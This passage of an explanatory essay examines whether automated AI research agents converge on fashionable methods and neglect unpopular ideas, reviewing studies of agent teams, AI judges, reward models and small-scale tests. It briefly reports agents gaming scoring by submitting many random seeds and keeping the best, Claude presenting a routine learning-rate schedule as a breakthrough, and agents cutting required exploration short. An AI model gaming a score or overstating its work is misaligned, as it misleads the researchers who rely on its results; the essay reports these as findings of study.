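$$1-\binom{K-G}{C}\Big/\binom{K}{C}$$

In the imaginary field where three of 100 unpopular directions deserve more work, nine agents working on nine different directions have a 25% chance of including a good one. If they bunch on two directions, the chance is 6%. Agents would have to cover 63 directions to reach 95%, and extra agents help only if they work on directions that no other agent has covered.

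### Nine agents with and without assigned directions

In a study of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, Wen and colleagues tested the effect of giving agents different research directions to start from. They ran two teams of nine agents. Each agent in one team received a different direction, vague enough that it had to work out the concrete idea itself. The other team received no starting directions. The agents worked in separate sandboxes but shared their findings on a forum and could download one another's code.

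To follow the variety of ideas, the researchers had Claude sort each proposal into one of eleven families. These included self-training, in which a model learns from labels it has produced itself, as well as data filtering and combining several models. They then computed the Shannon entropy of the team's current ideas:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{11} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of ideas in family $i$. The entropy is 3.17 bits if nine agents work in nine different families, 1.58 bits if three agents work in each of three families, and 0 if all nine work in one family.

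The team without assigned directions soon concentrated on self-training and a few other families of methods. This diversity collapse matches the amplification prediction. The team with assigned directions stayed spread out, improved faster, and finished with the higher score, the 0.97 mentioned earlier.

Some of the successes came in directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, as would have to happen for the rescue prediction to be right. The methods they describe vary a good deal. One, which scored 0.93, first looks inside the strong model for a signal that separates true answers from false ones, without using any labels. It gives more weight to training examples where this signal agrees with the weak model. After ordinary training, it tries small random changes to the weights and moves toward those that make the model's answers more confident and consistent, so this last stage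 doesn't need backpropagation. Another method, which scored 0.68, simply trains on the examples the weak model is most confident about before moving on to the full set.

Wen and colleagues suggest that if only the final results matter, it is debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity". That is plausible when a test takes less than two hours, as theirs did, because an agent can be wrong about most directions and still have time to find one that works.

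The comparison between the teams is weaker evidence than the size of the scores suggests, because there was only one team of each kind. Teammates also read each other's findings, so nine agents aren't nine independent trials. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring, and some exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored highest. Part of the 0.97 may reflect luck or overfitting. Still, the best method also worked on new datasets of mathematics and programming problems, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

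In a larger test, the researchers took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They tried just one simple way of extracting the larger model's preferences, and they suspect it was not the right one.

Small tests can also make a good direction look bad. Approaches that used reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, mostly failed on the small models in this study, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable ones. A team that dropped every low-scoring direction would lose these approaches.

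The variety in the agents' work also depended on the list of directions they received. When the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool was again heavily skewed toward self-training, and the agents made much less progress. More rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. Many ideas in the pool also sounded sensible but didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted computing power that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad result.

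### A follow-up in which different starting points did not help

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner later asked teams of five agents to correct ten known failings of small language models, such as deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each failing had its own set of tests. The agents read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and tried it for about half an hour on one chip. A forum and a leaderboard showed them how the others were doing.

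The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had published on these failings. They compared 30 runs that each started from one human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving each agent in a team of five a different human idea didn't help either. Across the ten failings, the variety of methods stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while the scores kept rising, and teams that explored more broadly did not do better.

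This comparison has 30 runs on each side, so it is much larger than the one between two teams of nine. But it tests something slightly different, because these agents had to begin by faithfully implementing one specific idea, while the agents in the earlier study started from vague directions. Specific ideas had worked badly in that study too. The agents here could also abandon the human idea after a fair trial, and all of them had read the same kind of literature survey, so both groups may have ended up using similar methods.

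The agents converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed a single 2023 paper and trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and most of these used the same popular version. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. The convergence is the clearest sign so far that agents that run experiments, rather than only writing proposals, follow research fashion.

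On two of the failings, the agents switched from ordinary training on good answers to preference optimization once preference optimization scored better, although both techniques are mainstream. An AI judge gave the winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking novelty scores of 39 and 42, slightly higher than the 36 and 41 it gave the human ideas. An individual agent's method could therefore look as original as a person's, and the similarity between agents' methods is visible only when one compares many of them.

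It is harder to tell whether the convergence did any harm. Trying other methods gains little if a popular direction already contains one of the best available. That may be true of deception, where the agents closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score. On sycophancy they closed only 26%, the lowest figure for any of the ten failings. A neglected approach might have done better there, or sycophancy may be hard to remove from that model by any method.

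To force the agents away from the usual methods, Chen and colleagues did two extra runs, one for sycophancy and one for power seeking, in which an agent could test a method only if the AI judge rated it novel enough. The novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, and its score on the main tests was as good as before or better. In a separate audit, where another AI held open-ended conversations with the trained models, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So the agents could do good work outside the popular approach when required to, but with only one run for each failing, it isn't clear how often they would.

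### Narrowing within a long run

A single agent can also start broadly and then settle on one idea. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the best available models for 20 scientific benchmarks and asked them to improve the scores. The tasks ranged from finding dead trees in images to predicting how power flows through an electrical grid. Each run had eight high-end chips and 12 hours. On every benchmark, at least one agent beat the published result.

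Early in a run the agents had varied ideas, but once something worked they spent most of their time adjusting it. For example, an agent might find in the first hour that a certain activation function (the nonlinear function in a network's units) helped, then often spend the rest of the run tuning random seeds and learning rates around it. Adjusting such settings, called hyperparameter tuning, was the most common strategy for all three agents whose logs the researchers analyzed. Claude also repeatedly presented a standard learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough, and an agent that mistakes routine adjustments for new ideas is unlikely to notice that it has stopped exploring.

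These agents at least had a score to guide them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the two six-day projects, mentioned earlier, that ended in rejected papers. The team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued that human AI researchers herd. Each agent received the research question of an unpublished paper, with no hint of the answer, and the researchers who wrote that paper judged the agent's work.

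The proposals were reasonable, and several matched the human researchers' own early hypotheses. The problems arose when the agents tested the proposals. The instructions required each agent to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a second AI agreed that the agent had explored enough. One agent set aside 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. It had planned to compare three methods but dropped the other two after the first gave some modestly positive results.

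Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. They tended to test the boldest hypothesis first on a small or artificial dataset, reject it when the test failed, and move on to the next, so they ended up with the weakest. Neither fundamentally changed direction afterwards, even though AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in the work and more than half of the API budget (the money for running the AI model) was left. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same failings.

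Two projects are a small sample, but quick rejection is a particular problem for neglected ideas. If the field has dropped a direction, the easy tests have probably already gone badly, and an agent that repeats them will drop it too. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, these agents had a reasonable chance of picking an ambitious direction but a very high chance of giving it up.

### When agents share their results

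Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the preprint site alphaXiv led the largest study of agents working in parallel, *A Society of AI Scientists*. According to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents in 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace for 12 weeks. People ran the laboratories and set the topics and budgets, while the agents did the research and wrote 936 studies. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models, so many of them had similar judgments from the start.

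In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores chose approaches similar to an early leader's instead of exploring. This adds to the correlation between copies of a model. Even agents that start with different approaches can converge if they all see the same leaderboard and copy whoever is ahead.

The agents' biggest topic was continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Only 20% of their 125 main studies on it introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem without proposing a solution. The comparison favors the human papers, which had all passed review at major conferences. In a separate blind comparison with ordinary human preprints, two AI judges rated the agents' work only 0.39 points lower for novelty on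 a ten-point scale.

According to Maier, the agents' chains of citations were also no deeper than expected by chance. The agents wrote many separate studies but showed little sign of building long lines of work on one another's results. Such a community would have trouble pursuing a direction that needs sustained effort from many researchers. But the agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned equal credit, and fewer than a quarter of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. A good record of failures could help someone decide whether an abandoned idea was ever properly tested.

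Other research points to communication as a cause of convergence. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that adding agents to a group brings diminishing returns, and that groups converge faster when more of their members talk to each other. It attributes the collapse mainly to how the agents interact and less to the models themselves. In *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, Cui, Peng and colleagues gave interacting groups and single agents the same prompts on tasks that call for many different answers, and the single agents produced more varied answers.

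However, agents can do worse when they can't communicate. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a team working on sycophancy, the share of the gap it closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each setup was run only once. Wen and colleagues found that their agents did best when each had a full local copy of everyone's findings. Sharing helps agents improve an approach that already works, but it also draws them away from approaches that don't work yet. A laboratory might get some of the benefits of both isolation and sharing by keeping agents apart early on and letting them compare results later.

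### Remedies that change the proposals

A better instruction is the remedy that takes the least compute. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) had three leading models write slogans, short stories and new uses for everyday objects, with 150 answers for each task. The answers became more varied when the researchers told the model to make its answer stand out from others it might give, which took about 10% more tokens. Variety increased further when the model first named five broad directions and the researchers divided the 150 answers equally among them.

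With the second method, a direction that individual agents hardly ever choose would receive a fifth of the agents once it appeared on a list of five. The model would still have to think of that direction, but only once. This study did not test research problems, however, and all five directions on a list could still be popular ones.

In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried giving models less information, because they thought a detailed description of a problem leads a model to familiar solutions. They showed each model only a vague summary while it proposed ideas, then gave it the full description when it had to write the code. They tested five models on 12 tasks in biology, spaceflight, machine learning and neuroscience.

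They measured originality by how rarely an idea recurred among 112 proposals for the same task:

$$\text{originality} = 1 - \frac{\log g}{\log 112}$$

Here $g$ is the number of proposals that express the same idea. With the full description, average originality was 0.926, meaning a typical idea appeared about 1.4 times. With the vague summary it was only slightly higher, at 0.955, or about 1.2 times. Under one of the standard comparison prompts, a typical idea appeared between six and seven times, so most of the improvement over that prompt came from better wording rather than from leaving out information.

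Withholding information had a larger effect on non-obviousness, meaning how hard it is to predict an idea's success from existing knowledge. An AI judge's score for it rose from 0.609 to 0.713. This measure is more relevant to neglected ideas, because an idea that experts expect to fail has little existing evidence in its favor. The best 1% of proposals also performed somewhat better with less information, but the difference was about the size of the uncertainty.

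A third approach is to retrain the model. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes a small model whose training included unexpected changes of action, to expose it to less familiar behavior. Its coverage of seven types of research rose from 0.738 to 0.943, or about 1.4 more types. Such training could raise $q$ for every copy at once, but a model that covers every type of research could still apply them all to fashionable subjects.

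### Remedies that manage the search

Other remedies leave the model alone and change how a system divides its experiments.

Zhong and colleagues wrote plug-in skills for their agents in the form of short instruction documents. One instructs the agent to act as a "crazy research scientist" who despises hyperparameter tuning, and to read widely before planning. Another explains how to keep the chips in use. Once an hour, the agent uses a checklist to assess whether it is designing creative experiments or just adjusting settings.

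Choi and colleagues built AIM, a system that sorts ideas into clusters and ranks both the clusters and the ideas within them. For each parallel branch, AIM then chooses whether to use a high-ranked option or explore a less certain one. In one example, two branches drew on the same cluster. The branch with a high-ranked idea scored 0.119, and the branch with an idea ranked fifth out of six scored 0.377, matching the best result so far.

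*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) deals with long runs that get stuck on one idea. The system periodically splits a run into several branches, each of which keeps the files produced so far but starts with an empty chat history. It then continues from the branch with the highest score.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Does it widen the set of directions? |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in skills | Average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1% with Claude Opus and from 4.4% to 8.1% with Codex | Yes, on some tasks |
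| AIM | 67.0 against 65.4 for the best rival on one group of tasks, 55.8 against 50.9 on another | Yes, within a given task |
| Fork-and-flush | Average score rose from 0.45 to 0.71 on 11 tasks | Only until it picks a branch |
| Selective retention | Discards half of all proposals and keeps 82% of the most useful 5% | No, it narrows the set |

*Each study uses its own scale, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable between rows.*

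The skills produced the clearest change in the kind of idea that agents tried. On the power-grid task, Claude Opus improved the published result by 64.4% without the skills and by 91.0% with them. The further gain came from making the laws of electricity the main training objective and using the network's answer as a starting point for solving the physical equations directly. Gains like this raise the average considerably, but the median benchmark improved by only about five percentage points, and the skills made Codex's result on the same power-grid task worse. Since the agents received all three skills together, some of the benefit may have come from keeping the chips in use.

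AIM's gains depended on the task. On a problem with many possible algorithms, systems that search over ideas explored much more widely than systems that only revise code. But on a task about choosing training data, AIM scored 61.8, while a system that kept revising its best program scored 82.7. Choi and colleagues suspect that success there depended on refining one recipe. This fits their formula, in which breadth has little value when most directions are about equally good. *SwarmResearch* (2026) describes a system in which a coordinating agent adjusts the balance between breadth and refinement by deciding how many other agents should work in parallel at each stage. It performed comparably to or better than rival methods on 13 of 15 tasks.

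Both parts of fork-and-flush helped on their own. Clearing the chat history without splitting the run raised the score from 0.45 to 0.55, and splitting without clearing raised it to 0.57. An agent's own history seems to hold it back, as a community's literature might. The fresh branches explore, but only one is kept after each comparison.

For selective retention, the second half of their method, Xu and colleagues trained a model on more than 40,000 earlier proposals and their test results to discard weak new proposals before anyone ran them. The model kept 82% of the most useful proposals, compared with 50% for a random choice. The full method produced better final results than an existing system on all five tasks they tried. One of the winning programs found anomalies in data using an idea from the physics of superconductors.

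These remedies might still abandon or undervalue a direction that does badly at first and well later. Given the digit-recognition scores of 1998, fork-and-flush would have dropped plain neural networks and continued with the SVM. A selective-retention model trained on many such results would have learned to discard neural networks before testing them. AIM might occasionally have explored them but would have ranked them low.

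An agent that can find out *why* an idea failed has a better chance of rescuing it. Wen and colleagues make this argument against evolutionary search, which generates new ideas from the highest-scoring ones. Such a search can favor directions that few agents have tried, but it evaluates each idea only by its score. If training fails because of one bad setting, the search may abandon the whole direction, while an agent that reads the training log can correct the setting and try again.

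Computers in the 1990s were too slow for large plain networks, so diagnosis alone would not have been enough. An agent would have needed a permanent assignment and a protected budget to keep working on the networks through the years when SVMs got better results. The agents in the Anthropic studies had only a starting direction, which they were free to leave.

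## How ideas are judged and tested

An agent assigned to an unpopular idea still needs compute to test it. A person or program has to judge the idea promising, and the compute budget has to cover a test large enough to show the idea's strengths. The evidence on judgment mostly supports the prediction that automated researchers would reinforce research fashion, because scientists prefer ideas close to their own, and AI judges that learn from ratings or citations learn current tastes. AI systems have become very good at designing small experiments, but small experiments can favor the wrong method even when the researcher is unbiased.

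### What scientists are willing to pursue

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge AI-generated hypotheses about their own research questions. They took the central puzzle from each of a set of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses about it. Each preprint author then rated five hypotheses on how novel, feasible and likely to be true each was, and on how willing they were to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

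The scientists were more willing to pursue a hypothesis if it resembled the one in their own paper. They rated such hypotheses as less novel but more feasible and more probable. Probability mattered most to their willingness. In the statistical model, an extra point of probability raised willingness by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A hypothesis rated one point less probable therefore needs about two and a half more points of novelty to compensate. An abandoned idea scores low on both novelty and probability, because people have heard of it before and doubt that it works.

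Preferring probable ideas is sensible when tests are expensive, and people may favor ideas like their own because they have the right skills and equipment. But highly cited scientists were also less willing to pursue the hypotheses, even though they didn't rate them as any less novel, feasible or probable. All the respondents knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may explain some of this reluctance. The study also left out the preprint site that most AI researchers use, so its evidence about their field is indirect.

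One result supports the prediction that automated researchers would revive neglected ideas. Models that didn't reason before answering proposed hypotheses similar to one another, but the hypotheses from reasoning models were about as varied as the human authors'. The models were given the question, so this doesn't show that they would choose varied questions themselves. If the result holds for AI research, though, the way ideas are judged and tested may be a bigger obstacle to neglected ideas than a shortage of varied proposals.

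### Automated judges

People can't read every proposal that a large group of agents writes, so AI systems will probably do much of the judging. Bao and colleagues gave three AI systems the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists. The correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, so the AI ratings accounted for at most 12% of the variation in the human ones. The AI judges placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. The AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the AI hypotheses 6.67 for novelty and the authors' hypotheses 4.36.

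A judge that approves almost every proposal may not help unpopular ideas. If a laboratory can test only 50 of 5,000 proposals and most have nearly the same score, it has to choose among them some other way. A lottery would give an unfashionable idea the same 1% chance as any other. A manager who picks the proposals that look most like past successes would give it a much smaller chance.

*HindSight* (2026) compares an AI judge's ratings of research ideas with what researchers later published. It took 200 ideas from systems that could draw only on literature from before a cutoff date and checked them against papers published afterwards. The more novel the judge rated an idea, the less likely the idea was to match a later paper (a correlation of −0.29). The judge may have been rewarding ideas that merely sounded new. But any idea that matches no later paper scores zero on this test, including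 a good one that the whole field continues to neglect.

### Turning taste into a reward

An obvious improvement is to train a judge on experts' choices. Bao and colleagues did this with a reward model, a model that learns to score outputs as people would. It gives each hypothesis $i$ a score $s_i$, and training adjusts the scores so that the formula

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

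fits the scientists' actual preferences as well as possible. On new pairs of hypotheses in biology, the model picked the one the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. Conference reviewers agree with one another about which of two papers is better only 61% of the time, so this is a good imitation of expert judgment. Bao and colleagues warn that such models "encode current taste" and will need adjustment as fields change.

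The danger grows when a company uses the judge to train a system that proposes ideas. Suppose, as an invented example, that in 2000 experts preferred a kernel proposal to a neural-network proposal in three comparisons out of four. A reward model that fits these choices exactly gives kernels a lead of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points. Under the standard preference-training formula given earlier, the odds of a neural-network proposal then fall by a factor of $3^{1/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ lets the new model move further from the old one. If 10% of proposals were about neural networks before training, the share becomes 3.6% at $\beta = 1$, 1.2% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.14% at $\beta = 0.25$. In the last case the minority view nearly disappears, even though the reward model fits the experts' choices exactly, because training pushes the system toward high scores instead of reproducing the experts'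 disagreements.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The larger version of the model was right for 83% of pairs from 2025, after its training period. It also predicted which papers got better review scores and which got more attention online. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign of transferable scientific judgment, but a model that had only learned what is popular would probably show the same pattern.

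They then used a smaller judge to train an idea generator. The generator wrote several follow-up ideas for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. After training, three other language models preferred the larger generator's ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas. The starting papers were all highly cited ones from 2025, so they favored work that was already popular, as did the reward.

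Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over all future years, but they can only count the citations it has received so far. They acknowledge that some important papers get few citations at first. A judge trained on citations from the late 1990s would probably have given deep networks low scores because papers about them had few citations at the time.

*TIGER* (2026) warns that a reward model may also give high scores to polished descriptions, repackaged literature or claims about experiments that nobody has run. But its goal of learning one particular researcher's taste suggests a partial remedy for fashion. A laboratory could train different generators on the tastes of different people, including a few dissenters. That would restore some of the disagreement that a workforce of identical agents lacks, although someone would still have to decide which dissenters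 to include.

A model of research fashion can even help people avoid it. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi points out that systems for predicting research learn only from work that people completed and published, and that their predictions can steer scientists toward the predicted topics. He also describes an exception, a system by Sourati and Evans for materials science and biomedicine that models which researchers know about which subjects. It can therefore identify "alien" hypotheses, which look promising but which nobody is well placed to think of. A company could do something similar in AI research by subtracting an idea's predicted popularity from its reward, though somebody would have to want this, as with assigning agents to unpopular directions.

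### Judgments before and after the work

Expert opinion is also a poor guide to how an idea turns out in practice. In an earlier study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, experts rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the AI side sampled extensively while each person contributed one idea, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on each. Expert reviewers scored the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

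| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

*Average scores out of 10 before and after researchers carried out the ideas, from Si, Hashimoto and Yang.*

The AI ideas lost the whole advantage they had in the initial ratings. Their final scores were lower than those of the human ideas, but the difference is not statistically significant when each idea is counted once. Initial ratings mostly correlated only weakly with final ones, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was negative. A funder who relied on the initial ratings would have backed the AI ideas and gained nothing by it. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. All the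 ideas were meant to fit into three months, so the study can't show how experts would misjudge an idea that needs years or a large computer.

The judge can also be trained on results instead of opinions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that had competed in the same paper and trained GPT-4.1 to predict the winner from descriptions alone. With a tool for finding related papers, the model picked the winner in 77% of new pairs, while untrained models did no better than chance. On a small sample of 45 pairs about language models, it got 29 right, while a majority vote of five experts got 22, no better than chance. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got a similar 77.1% from a much smaller model trained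 on public leaderboards, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

Judges like these are better for neglected ideas, because they credit a method that won its comparisons even if experts disliked it. But they learn only which methods won at the scale researchers could test at the time, so in 2000 they would have had no reason to predict that neural networks would later outperform other methods.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program to run ideas instead of predicting their results. One task was to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. An evolutionary search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1. On a second task, improving a model's mathematical reasoning, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student's result in a Stanford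 course.

When the team instead trained a model with the experimental results as its reward, the average idea improved but the best idea did not. The model converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement. This can happen even when every test is fair. Suppose a safe adjustment always gains one point, while a bold idea has a 2% chance of gaining 20 points and otherwise gains nothing. The bold idea gains 0.4 points on average, so training to raise the average favors the adjustment. Yet a laboratory that tried 100 bold ideas would have an 87% chance of at least one 20-point gain. Researchers keep the best result and can discard the rest, so a reward based on the average is the wrong one for finding neglected ideas.

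Newer models are much better at designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data. A separate AI wrote all the code, so the study compared how well they chose experiments and interpreted the results. Each attempt could use one graphics chip for up to 40 hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. A researcher with that skill can test roughly twice as many ideas, popular or not, with the same compute.

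Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most of the stronger ones combined published components, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this result doesn't show that AI lacks imagination. Problems of this size may simply reward good combinations.

The test also doesn't cover choosing which problems are worth solving. Each problem came with a clear score, which unusual research directions often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop.

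### When small tests favor the wrong method

Even perfect judgment about small experiments would not be enough. Consider another invented example, with one kernel method and one neural network. Their error rates depend on the number of training examples $n$:

$$E_{\text{kernel}}(n) = 0.08 + n^{-0.5} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{network}}(n) = 0.01 + 2.5\,n^{-0.3}$$

The first number in each formula is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The kernel learns quickly, but its error can never fall below 8% because its fixed measure of similarity misses something about the problem. The network starts badly and learns slowly, but its error can eventually get close to 1%.

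| Training examples | Kernel error | Network error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.2% | 32.5% |
| 10,000 | 9.0% | 16.8% |
| 100,000 | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.1% | 5.0% |

*Error rates in the invented example. The curves cross at about 132,000 examples.*

A researcher who can afford only 1,000 or even 10,000 examples will choose the kernel, whether or not they know or care which method is fashionable. Having a hundred agents repeat the small test doesn't help, because they will all find the kernel ahead, and their agreement will make the field more confident in it. A run on a million examples costs at least a thousand times as much as one on a thousand, and few people would fund it for a method that is losing by 21 points.

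In real research, the rankings of methods do change with model size, though not always in favor of the less established method. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) reviews competing procedures for adjusting a network's weights during training. In one study of models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage of a newer family of procedures shrank as the models grew, and the rankings also changed with the length of training. Small tests can therefore overstate a new idea's strengths as well as hide them. They may have overstated those of the method from Anthropic's automated project that gave no clear gain on a production model.

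Automated researchers may not notice when a finding from a small test fails to hold in a larger one. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designed image classifiers, first on a dataset with 10 classes and then, with a larger network, on one with 100. In the first phase, accuracy rose by 0.68 points when the agent stopped using mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images. In the second phase, mixup raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent had carried the old setting over without comment, and it rechecked its earlier findings only after a person told it to. The dataset changed along with the network's size, so scale may not be the whole explanation, but an agent that drops an idea after a small test could similarly fail to recheck it at a larger scale.

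### Fitting trends and reserving compute

One reply is that a good researcher looks at how fast each method improves as well as which is ahead. In the invented example, ten times as much data cuts the kernel's error by about a fifth and the network's by about half. If both trends continue, the kernel will reach 5.9% at a million examples and the network 4.5%. The kernel forecast is too low because the kernel's error cannot fall below 8%, but the researcher still picks the right method without running the large test.

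This idea predates the kernel era. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) proposed predicting how well a classifier would do on a full dataset without training it on all the data, so that resources could go to the most promising candidates. They worked at Bell Labs, and two of them, Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, later helped develop the SVM. So the field had a way to predict full-dataset performance from small tests shortly before it turned away from neural networks.

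The forecasts are fragile, however. If the network's error at 10,000 examples had been 19% instead of 16.8%, the same calculation would have predicted 6.5% at a million and favored the kernel. Random starting weights or poorly chosen settings could easily cause a difference that large. Two measurements also can't show where a curve will level off. A second network with an error floor of 7% could match the first at 1,000 and 10,000 examples, yet end up at 8.4%, slightly worse than the kernel. A test at 100,000 examples would distinguish the two networks, because their errors would be 8.9% and 10.8%, but it would require ten times as many examples.

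According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), regular trends extend down to very small models, but only when researchers tune every model fully. This puts neglected methods at a disadvantage, because people already know good settings for the popular ones. Cheap AI labor could supply the patient tuning this requires, which takes little compute at small sizes. But the agents would have to be more careful about noise than they are now. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

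Another reply is to reserve compute for the methods that improve fastest. Suppose a laboratory has 100 methods to compare, and the compute for each run is proportional to the number of examples. It could try all 100 on 10,000 examples, the ten best on 100,000 and the single best on a million. Each round uses the same amount of compute, and the three together use 3% of what it would take to try every method on a million. If the laboratory picks the methods with the lowest error, it may well eliminate the network in the first round. If it picks those whose error has fallen most since an earlier trial on 1,000 examples, the network has a much better chance, because its error has dropped by almost 16 points and the kernel's by about two.

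A weakness of this rule is that bad methods can improve quickly too. A method with an error of $0.20 + 5n^{-0.4}$ falls from 52% to 33% between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, a bigger drop than the network's, but it never gets below 20%. Under the rule, the laboratory would fund this method's next test as well. Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples the network improves slightly more, so the laboratory would then make the right choice, having paid for one medium-sized test of a bad method. That seems a cheap way to avoid dropping a good method too early, but someone has to set the money aside before the results look good, and a scheduler that simply ranks ideas by their latest scores would never do so.

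### Benchmarks as a filter

A benchmark, which is a shared task with a dataset and a score, filters ideas by setting both the size of the test and what counts as success. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks first made deep learning's success possible and then discouraged work on alternatives.

An early contest in speech recognition helped revive a neglected method. The US defense research agency DARPA, whose managers wanted a measurable return on their grants, held it in 1987. One entry used hand-written rules, and the other used hidden Markov models, which estimate from recorded speech how likely each sequence of sounds and words is. The statistical method dated from the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering". It won narrowly, and a year later it won decisively against a larger field. The test did not depend on what anyone thought of the method, and computers and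 datasets had by then become large enough for it to do well.

AlexNet's victory in 2012 followed the same pattern. The ImageNet contest offered about 1.3 million labeled images, finally enough data to put the test to the right of the crossing point in the invented example. AlexNet's error was more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. With only 10,000 images, the result might have been different, even with fair judges.

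Koch and Peterson argue that the same system then worked against other approaches. They estimated publication rates from 90,000 papers at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. Work on deep learning grew rapidly from 2013, while the number of papers on rival methods stayed roughly level, so their share of the field shrank. A top score had become a normal requirement for publication, and the safest way to get one was to make a small change to the best existing system. The first paper on a new approach had to beat systems that had been refined for years.

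Automated researchers may depend on benchmark scores even more than people do, since they do their best work where a program can grade each attempt. Whether this helps a neglected idea depends on the size of the benchmark. If it is large enough, an agent can show that an unpopular method works without persuading anyone first, as happened in speech recognition. If it is small, thousands of agents will compete to improve the method that is already ahead.

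Reporting results differently would help a little. Early machine-learning papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples, but Koch and Peterson found that tables of final accuracy have largely replaced them. Agents could easily draw these curves for every method at small sizes. The curves had a bias, because they encouraged researchers to look for methods that learn from few examples, which was a strength of kernels. But in the invented example, a curve would have shown that the network was still improving fast at 10,000 examples, while a table would have shown only that it was eight points behind.

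## How growth and AI use change what a field studies

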